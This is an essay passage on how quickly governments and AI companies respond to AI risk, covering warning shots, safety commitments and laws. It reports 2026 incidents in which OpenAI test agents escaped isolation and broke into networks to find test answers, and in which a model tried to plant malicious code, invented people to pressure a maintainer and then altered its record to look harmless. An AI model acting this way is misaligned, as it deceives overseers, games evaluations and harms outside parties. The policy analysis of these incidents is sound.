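The quickest of the three took 17 months, even though Congress had been debating the subject for years. That is reasonably fast for oil, but it would be far too slow if Amodei was right in September 2026 that rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months.

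### Disasters that changed little

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and the well released more than ten times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez* had. The federal government suspended deep-water drilling for some months, broke up the agency that had supervised it and later tightened the rules for wells. But Congress passed nothing comparable to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, its response to the smaller *Exxon Valdez* spill. A bill passed the House that July but never passed the Senate, so a $75 million limit on what an oil company owed for most economic damage stayed in place.

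Deepwater Horizon may be more typical than the famous successes. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared 85 countries between 2007 and 2015. Each government had graded its own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk. About three-quarters reported some improvement, but countries that had suffered more frequent or severe disasters than usual improved no more than the rest and, if anything, slightly less.

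The result may not carry over fully to industrial accidents, because governments were grading themselves and a flood has no manufacturer to regulate. But the study avoids the usual mistake of looking only at disasters remembered for the laws they led to. It also found large differences between countries with similar experiences. Chile and Japan both had far more disaster deaths than usual, but Chile then reported one of the biggest improvements while Japan reported almost none.

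### Would an AI disaster be persuasive?

In 2026 a group of AI governance researchers proposed eight tests for whether a warning shot would lead to effective action. The event must be likely, and it must happen while people can still prevent the main harm. It must be visceral enough to make an impression, sudden enough that people experience it together, and unexpected enough to change their minds. People must attribute it to AI, and it must produce a backlash against AI development rather than enthusiasm for more of it. A suitable policy must also be available, with people ready to argue for it.

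The researchers applied the first seven tests to three kinds of event and found serious weaknesses in all of them.

A pandemic that someone started with AI's help might not lead governments to regulate AI, even though it would be sudden and visceral. People might not learn that AI was involved, because a germ designed with AI might look like a natural one. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, which killed somewhere between 15 and 35 million people. Governments would also want AI's help with vaccines and monitoring, so the pandemic might speed up AI development. If it was severe, they could be too busy responding to it to regulate AI.

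Military use of AI has grown gradually, without a single shocking event, and commanders like the results. Armed robots controlling a crowd in a rich democracy would shock people, but they might blame the police or the manufacturer. In Ukraine, robots replace soldiers who might otherwise die, which makes the public want more of them. If AI suddenly made one country's drones much better, other governments would probably spend more on AI to catch up.

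A cyberattack on power, water or fuel supplies looks more likely to prompt action. In 2021 criminals attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, causing fuel shortages and panic buying in the southeastern United States. They didn't need advanced AI to do it, but investigators could probably tell if a future attacker had used AI. However, people are used to news of cyberattacks, and the obvious response is to buy AI for defence.

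The researchers conclude that there may never be a warning shot that produces an appropriate response, so governments should act without waiting for one. Before they began, they already believed that anyone who builds superintelligence with present knowledge will kill everybody, and they wanted an immediate halt to more capable general AI, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, also proposes. These views make the backlash test very demanding. Plane crashes, for example, have made flying much safer without turning the public against aeroplanes. Someone who would be satisfied with compulsory safety testing could count more events as successes.

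They also grade one kind of event at a time, although there could be many warning shots. If each had only a 10% chance of prompting action, the chance that at least one of ten independent events would do so is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real events aren't independent, and their effects could build up or wear off. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that repeated disasters create opportunities for new laws more often than a single one does. The framework paper raises the opposite concern, that each slightly worse accident will seem normal after the last.

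*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence capable of defeating humanity would have no reason to make a clumsy attempt first, a problem that preparation would not solve. Any warning must therefore come from a weaker system, and developers could blame that system's weakness and say that a more intelligent model would be safer.

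The supplement uses COVID-19 as its example of a wasted warning. Some scientists alter viruses to make them more dangerous, and experts had warned for years that one might escape from a laboratory. Nobody knows whether that happened in 2019, but even the possibility was a good reason to stop the riskiest experiments. Most of them were still legal in August 2025. The supplement also describes a shock that did lead to drastic action. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. The Cuyahoga fire also led to action that some people already wanted, but with a better result.

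### The case for expensive mistakes

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended the view that warning shots would prompt action in a 2020 debate on an online forum. He expected company leaders and politicians to ignore theoretical arguments and laboratory demonstrations, but to listen once AI failures cost real money.

Shah imagined a company whose AI takes orders in restaurants. Customers discover that it gives free meals to people who tell it a sad story. The company loses millions of dollars in days and takes the system down. After a few months, its engineers find that the AI could influence tips more than prices during training, so it learned to give a dollar in tips a hundred times as much weight as a dollar in sales, and customers who feel guilty tip well. Safety researchers then use the case to explain how an AI can become very capable while pursuing the wrong goal.

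Daniel Kokotajlo had trouble imagining AIs that would fail in a way that gave useful warning, because they seemed likely to be either clever enough to hide their aims or too stupid to have dangerous ones. He also thought a few months was a long time to spend on an investigation, and that companies might apply a quick fix and carry on.

His best objection was that people could mistake a lack of warning shots for evidence of safety. He described a company that builds a much bigger model and dismisses fears of a takeover because nothing smaller has gone badly wrong. Shah found this scenario quite likely and said he would probably make a similar argument himself. He reasoned that if abilities grow steadily, a dangerous system should have slightly less dangerous predecessors that fail visibly.

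Shah agreed that his optimism depended heavily on a slow takeoff. He put the chance of doom at about 80% if AI went very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

### The incidents of July 2026

The framework leaves two other kinds of warning for later study: AI systems that escape human control, and whistleblowing by developers' staff. Something close to both happened in the summer of 2026.

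In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the AI agents got online anyway, communicated without permission, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents obtained some private data, but it didn't improve their scores.

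Both OpenAI and Hattiangadi et al. call this incident reward hacking, which means seeking a high score in an unintended way. Even robot vacuum cleaners do this. But OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, which it says today's models make possible.

OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. An internal team noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who later managed the response didn't know its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff looked into an alert on 27 June and decided not to stop the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. In a preliminary account on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible but didn't mention the signs from May. It therefore took OpenAI about eight weeks from the first observation to acknowledge the problem publicly,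 although its staff were supposed to be looking for this kind of danger.

OpenAI's later response was faster and more costly. It restricted access to the main model, paused part of the training of models it meant to release, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Shah had predicted roughly this kind of response. But on 3 September, 44 days after admitting responsibility, OpenAI released Astra, which its president said might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

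The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

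AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off safeguards, and some of the tasks had mistakes that made them look impossible to solve legitimately. Its investigators couldn't yet tell whether the model had believed its targets were fictional. In October AISI published a further study of why Mythos 5 attempted the attack.

Both incidents count against Kokotajlo's suspicion that AIs would be either too clever to catch or too stupid to matter. These agents could break into a company or deceive a stranger, but they left plenty of evidence. The incidents don't show that more capable systems will be as easy to catch. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success.

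### A resignation gets more attention than the attack

Researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, announced on 8 September, set off the widest public alarm, seven weeks after OpenAI's admission. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) says he had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he considered their safety work real but inadequate to the pressure it was under. Forlini (2026) reports that his post was viewed more than 150 million times within two days. Amodei then called for a slowdown on 12 September.

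Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said much the same before without this reaction. Coxon's post did no harm and had no particular location, so it wasn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense. It was closer to what Kingdon called a symbol, which catches on because it expresses something people already half believe. The July incidents may have led people to that belief, but there is no way to test whether the post would have drawn the same reaction in September without them.

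### What politicians did

The first bill came two days after OpenAI's admission. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $20 million a day. The sponsors had probably started drafting the bill before they knew of OpenAI's role, since two days is very little time to write one.

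Two more proposals appeared on 3 September. One was a House bill on the security of AI agents, introduced by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, who are from opposite parties. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) connects the bill to the Hugging Face attack. Common Dreams notes that the bill's guidelines would be voluntary.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, announced a much stronger bill. It would ban superintelligence permanently, with prison terms of up to 20 years, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. According to the announcement, no leading company had taken meaningful steps to keep its earlier promises to stop if its technology became unsafe. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had described its training pause a week earlier.

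After Coxon's resignation, older bills attracted new interest. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal demanded a vote on their bill for a federal programme to test AI systems. They wrote that the attacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. But they had introduced the bill in 2025, so the attacks gave them a better argument for something they already wanted. Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were also involved in new talks. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a report that the resignation was the main motive for these talks.

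On the framework's eight tests, the July attack on Hugging Face does fairly well:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Likely | It happened |
| Timely | Apparently, though nobody knows where the point of no return is |
| Visceral | Weak, because nobody was hurt |
| Sudden | Partly, because details came out over six weeks |
| Unexpected | To most of the public, but not to safety researchers |
| Attributed to AI | Yes, and the developer confirmed it within five days |
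| Backlash | Some, including a proposed ban |
| Response available | Several bills, but little time to pass them |

House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess, which was about to begin and would last until after the November elections. He warned against smothering American innovation. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, but two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with six AI companies. By 21 October, three months after OpenAI's admission, none of the bills had become law.

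The government moved much faster when it already had the power to act. In June, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Roll Call reports that the Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, and the department lifted the restrictions before the end of the month. If a new law took as long after the July attack as the Oil Pollution Act took after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, it would be enacted in December 2027.

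## Have the promises and laws on AI kept pace so far?

By late October 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills that followed the July incidents. But leading developers had been publishing safety promises since 2023, and a European law already bound the makers of the most capable models. Governments moved much faster on AI than on climate change, counting from the first widespread alarm about each, but most of what they produced is weak and some of it has become weaker.

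### The three lags applied to AI

The recognition lag depends mostly on which warning we count from. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that if people build a machine they can't interrupt in time, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. His worry was right, but no machine of his day came close to justifying it, so 1960 is as unfair a starting point for AI as Arrhenius's 1896 paper is for climate change. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is a fairer one because it explained in detail how the harm might come about, as the environmental warnings had to do.

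In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

| Stage | Date or length for AI |
|---|---|
| Credible warning | July 2014 |
| Official acceptance | November 2023 |
| Binding rule in force for the most capable models | August 2025 |
| Measurable fall in the harm | No date possible yet |
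| Recognition lag | 9 years |
| Decision lag | 21 months |
| Effect lag | Not measurable |

The recognition lag is five months if we instead count from May 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Both figures are far below the 27 years it took for climate change to be accepted.

The decision lag looks a little shorter than it should. Europe had a long head start because it had proposed its AI law in 2021, for reasons that had little to do with catastrophe. The European Commission also couldn't fine the developers of these models until August 2026, so the lag is 33 months if a rule counts only once somebody can enforce it.

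Nobody can measure an effect lag for AI, because the main harm hasn't occurred and so can't fall. If no catastrophe ever happens, that alone won't show whether the rules prevented one. With the ozone layer, scientists could at least measure the chlorine over Antarctica. The nearest substitute for AI is a count of incidents like those of July 2026, but a drop in reported incidents could mean that AI agents had become safer or better at hiding.

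The acceptance of 2023 didn't last everywhere, either. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that the 2025 statement on AI from the G7 group of rich democracies doesn't contain the word "safety". Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its AI institute's name, and the United States renamed its own institute and told it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation. Governments have gone back on climate commitments too, but this reversal took less than two years.

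A delay of twenty-one months would matter little for the climate, but AI changed a great deal in less than two and a half years. Anthropic (2026) describes the language models of September 2023 as "essentially chat interfaces". By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions by themselves.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute pre-release access.

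The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more detailed promises. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), more companies joined later. By February 2025, 20 had signed.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable without safeguards. If safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

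This was a remarkable promise for a business to sign, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. As with the Glasgow forest declaration, there was no penalty for breaking the promise. By March 2025, twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to a count by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The twelve included nearly all the leading American developers, though xAI had published only a draft. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that had published nothing.

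Twenty-seven nations agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These would have dealt with part of the problem, but the Paris summit then turned to investment instead, and companies continued to set their own thresholds. Kraus notes that the United States and Britain refused to sign even the Paris summit's general statement on AI ethics.

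Some companies also made their promises conditional on what their competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind said it might adopt some measures only if other companies adopted similar ones, though later that year it also tightened its framework by adding the risks that a model might manipulate people or resist being shut down. These conditions make sense for each company, but if every company's promise depends on what the others do, a single defection could release them all.

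### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the last. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still, in its own words, "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

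Anthropic keeps a public list of its changes, which makes it easier to check than most companies:

| Version | Main change | Effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests models every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Tighter |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stops requiring protection against sophisticated insiders at the third level | Looser |
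| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaces hard commitments with public goals; adds regular risk reports | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the trust that oversees the company request outside reviews | Tighter |

Anthropic made the May 2025 change eight days before it first applied the third level's safeguards to a model. The change was small, but the timing was poor, because a standard is worth less if a company can adjust it just before having to meet it.

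The February 2026 change was much larger. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says explicitly that its own plans aren't hard commitments but "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards".

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous: a model could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge and still leave people unsure whether it was dangerous. Second, Washington had become hostile to regulation. Third, no single company could put the strictest safeguards in place alone. The research organisation RAND, for instance, said that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

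Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the company would show governments the evidence and they would require everyone to take the same precautions. It now says that government engagement is "not something that is happening organically as AI becomes more capable". This is direct evidence against the first premise of the cautious-coalition argument, a premise Anthropic had relied on.

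Karnofsky, the argument's main author, had by then joined Anthropic and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that the company had let people think it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replying to the post didn't remember Anthropic's staff mentioning this condition in conversations, and said that going from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but that admitting it was more honest than quietly breaking them later.

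Both sides have a point. A promise a company can't keep gives little protection, and the old policy might have failed when it was most needed. But a promise to pause is meant to hold even when pausing has become bad for business. Climate agreements loosened their terms in much the same way between Kyoto and Paris.

The softer goals have produced some results. Anthropic aimed to build an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards on biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it paid to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished the system in October 2026, almost three months early.

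### A threshold crossed

One of Anthropic's remaining thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace at which AI itself improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told American financial regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest released model probably hadn't met the threshold.

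METR's outside review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If so, Anthropic took nearly four months to recognise this despite having full access to its models and a team looking for it, and a government would presumably take longer.

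The 2025 policy required a set of safeguards if AI research accelerated dramatically, and Anthropic had promised not to continue without them. In 2026 it went ahead and sold shares to the public nine days after announcing that it had met the new threshold. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that, on the day before the sale, more than a thousand people had signed or would soon sign a statement about the risks the company was taking.

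Anthropic then slowed down somewhat, though no rule forced it to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that delaying the main training of its next model by six weeks helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. That is a good result, though it also suggests how many problems the normal pace had left in place. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lengthen the delay or abandon the practice next year without breaking a promise.

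### Europe's law

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The draft classified AI systems by their use. A system that screened job applicants counted as high-risk and needed checks before sale, while a spam filter needed almost none. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do either job.

France suggested covering such models in 2022. The French start-up Mistral then raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the Act could kill the company. By late 2023, Kraus recounts, France had joined Germany and Italy in arguing that the models' makers should regulate themselves. DuPont supported limits on CFCs once it expected to profit from the replacements. Mistral had no such reason to support the AI rules, and the French government now opposed them partly because it wanted a national champion.

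The rules survived in a weaker form, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties begin in stages:

| Duties | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |

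The amendment took effect in late July 2026, days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. Companies had complained, correctly, that the technical standards they needed weren't ready. Even so, the last of these duties will start more than seven years after the Commission proposed them. The EU has delayed its deforestation law in much the same way.

The postponement left the duties on general-purpose models in place, so it matters less for catastrophic risk than it seems. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue and can order a model off the European market.

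Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, doubts that the EU's rules will achieve much. It calls the code of practice for these models "highly contested and non-binding", and notes that the EU set aside only €1 billion to implement and enforce the whole Act, while the head of OpenAI has predicted that training a single model could one day cost $100 billion. The criticism of the code is slightly unfair, because the duties behind it are binding. A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but it must then show in some other way that it meets those duties. The criticism of the budget is harder to answer, because an inspector who can't afford to test a model has to rely on the developer's account of what it does.

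### American states and Washington

California's legislature first passed SB 1047, a much tougher bill than the state's current AI law, SB 53. It would have required developers of the largest models to build in a way to shut them down, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, and leave staff free to raise safety concerns.

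A company that breaks the California law faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Kraus reports that Anthropic was earning over $333 million a month by mid-2025. At that rate, it took in $1 million about every two hours.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. Legislators passed a version in June 2025 with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. Starting in January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

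Both laws improve on a voluntary promise because a company can no longer ignore a safety framework it has published. But they also give the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, and neither law defines how much risk is too much.

Federal politicians have tried to override even these laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without passing any federal rules to replace them. The Senate removed the clause by 99 to 1. A second attempt stalled in December, and Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose laws he considered too strict. Mato Grosso had put similar financial pressure on the soy traders.

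The accord that Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino, and Trump called it "morally binding". The Seoul promise had committed companies to stop two years earlier, but none of the accord's controls and audits does so.

Prospects for a federal law improved in November, when Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports growing calls for new restrictions. A bill would still need either the signature of a president who has called an AI takeover a hoax or two-thirds of the votes in each house. One possible bargain is a federal safety law that also cancels the state laws. Amodei opposes that and wants any federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". His outline asks for risk assessments, outside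 audits, evaluators inside each company, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a wider power to pace the industry. The state laws in force cover little beyond risk assessments.

A new law would also take time to have an effect. California's came into force three months after the governor signed it, and New York's will do so about a year after signing.

### An IPCC for AI

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, an equivalent of the climate panel's reports. About a hundred experts write it under Yoshua Bengio, with advisers from some 30 countries. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a separate 40-member body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the panel's findings.

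Both bodies copy the IPCC's basic design. They summarise existing research instead of doing their own, they bring in experts from many countries so that no government can dismiss the result as foreign propaganda, and they don't recommend policies. They left out the slowest part:

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded or commissioned | 1988 | 2023 | 2025 |
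| Full reports | Every five to eight years or so | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly |
| Governments approve the summary line by line | Yes | No | No |

The IPCC's approval sessions are exhausting, but a government that has agreed to every sentence finds it awkward to deny the science later. The AI reports come out faster because they skip such sessions, but they lose this benefit. Bengio's group published an interim report six months after the Bletchley summit and its first full report in January 2025.

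The IPCC also doesn't deserve much of the blame for the delay on climate change. Its first report came out in 1990, and governments signed the climate convention two years later. The long wait came afterwards, when governments had to agree on who would cut emissions, and a faster panel wouldn't have helped with that.

For AI, the research itself may be too slow. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to test whether its models help people with dangerous biology, and found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Even a panel that writes quickly will therefore often describe models that people have stopped using, if it waits for good evidence.

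The more serious weakness is political. The United States, where most of the leading developers are, declined to back the second International AI Safety Report in February 2026. That month it was also one of only two countries to vote against appointing the UN panel's members, while 117 voted in favour. Chatham House fears that because the UN seeks consensus, any agreement will be limited to the weakest terms that every country will accept. This risk is greater for the Dialogue, where governments negotiate, than for the panel, whose members serve as individuals.

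### Washington and Beijing

Chatham House also thought that rivalry between the United States and China had stalled talks on governing AI. The two governments then made more progress than it had expected. In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed both in his November essay.

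Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but didn't say what those guardrails were. China said in its account of the talks that AI should remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put that in a written statement.

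Kraus recalls that President Joe Biden and Xi had earlier agreed to limit AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, and that American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva. That effort lost momentum when the American government changed, much as American climate policy has.

Still, the United States and China, the two largest emitters, have moved faster on AI than they did on climate change. Their leaders were discussing limits on AI within about a year of the Bletchley summit. Their first major joint announcement on emissions came in 2014, 22 years after the climate convention.

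If an AI agent from one country attacks systems in the other, the incident channel could help each government tell an accident from an act of war, but it doesn't require either government to slow down. Chatham House argues that China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' models and training methods, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. None of the steps announced in the autumn calls for an inspection.

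## When should governments act on AI risk?

The United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents almost three years after the Bletchley declaration. That is quick by the standards of climate diplomacy, but what matters is how much time there is. Corrective action succeeds only if

recognition lag + decision lag + effect lag < time from the first credible warning to the point of no return.

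For the ozone layer, the lags added up to 26 years, which was short enough but would have been too long if industry had used bromine instead of chlorine.

Saving a year in any of the three lags helps equally, so a government gains as much by recognising a danger a year sooner as by passing a law a year sooner. Governments can also give themselves more time by slowing AI development or making society harder to damage.

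Nobody knows how long governments have to act on AI risk, so they can only lower their chance of acting too late. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of passing the point of no return. A government that needs five more years to act then has a 41% chance of being too late (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 19% for one that needs two.

### How far AI moves while governments write a rule

If a capability doubles every d months and a rule takes L months to put in place, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in the meantime. One suitable measure of capability is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model has an even chance of completing. METR (2026) found that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For models released since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time closer to four months.

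| Rule | Months taken | Growth if AI doubles every 7 months | Growth if AI doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI law, from signature to force | 3 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| US Oil Pollution Act, from spill to law | 17 | 5 times | 19 times |
| EU duties on the most capable models, from official acceptance to force | 21 | 8 times | 38 times |
| The same EU duties, counted from the first draft of the law | 51 | 156 times | 6,900 times |

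Actual growth over those 51 months was between the last two figures, because the faster pace began partway through. When the European Commission published its draft in April 2021, the best language models could handle software tasks that take a person seconds. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in the month the duties began, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes.

Governments had much more time to respond to carbon dioxide than they have with AI. Between the founding of the IPCC in 1988 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, the concentration of carbon dioxide rose 14%, from 352 to 401 parts per million. The excess over the pre-industrial level, which is a fairer measure, grew by only about two-thirds. The negotiators in Paris still faced the problem that scientists had described in 1988.

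### Capability is not harm

The growth factors describe what AI can do in tests. The chance of a catastrophe may not grow at the same rate, and it could stay close to zero for years and then jump. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide will cause, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how much a doubling of AI's time horizon would raise the risk.

The tests are also tidier than real work. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR compares its human testers to new hires who don't know the project. So an AI with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do an experienced professional's daily work.

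Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published about AI's performance in their own everyday work. Naam estimates that on 1 September 2026 the best models had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply real horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes. The gap may be smaller, because Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from other benchmarks, and some of the everyday tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

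Equal growth factors don't always mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The doubling time is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The formula therefore gives a reasonable idea of how quickly a rule goes out of date, though it is a poor guide to how quickly disaster approaches.

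### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why societies have trouble controlling new technologies. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol is a good example of this. In 1925 a ban would have hurt a few companies, but the government's committee found no good reason for one. By 1973 officials had much better evidence, but most of the country's roughly 100 million cars had been built to run on leaded petrol.

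Collingridge, who didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem, recommended decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong. For AI, that would mean being most careful about hard-to-reverse steps, such as publishing a powerful model's weights or letting a hospital or power grid become unable to run without AI.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence improves. For example, a border closure is most useful at the start of an epidemic, when officials know least about the disease. By the time they understand it, the infection may have spread too far for the closure to help. Kolt and colleagues think the EU's AI Act handles this badly, because it defines large-scale risk partly by what is "reasonably foreseeable", and AI's abilities often can't reasonably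 be foreseen.

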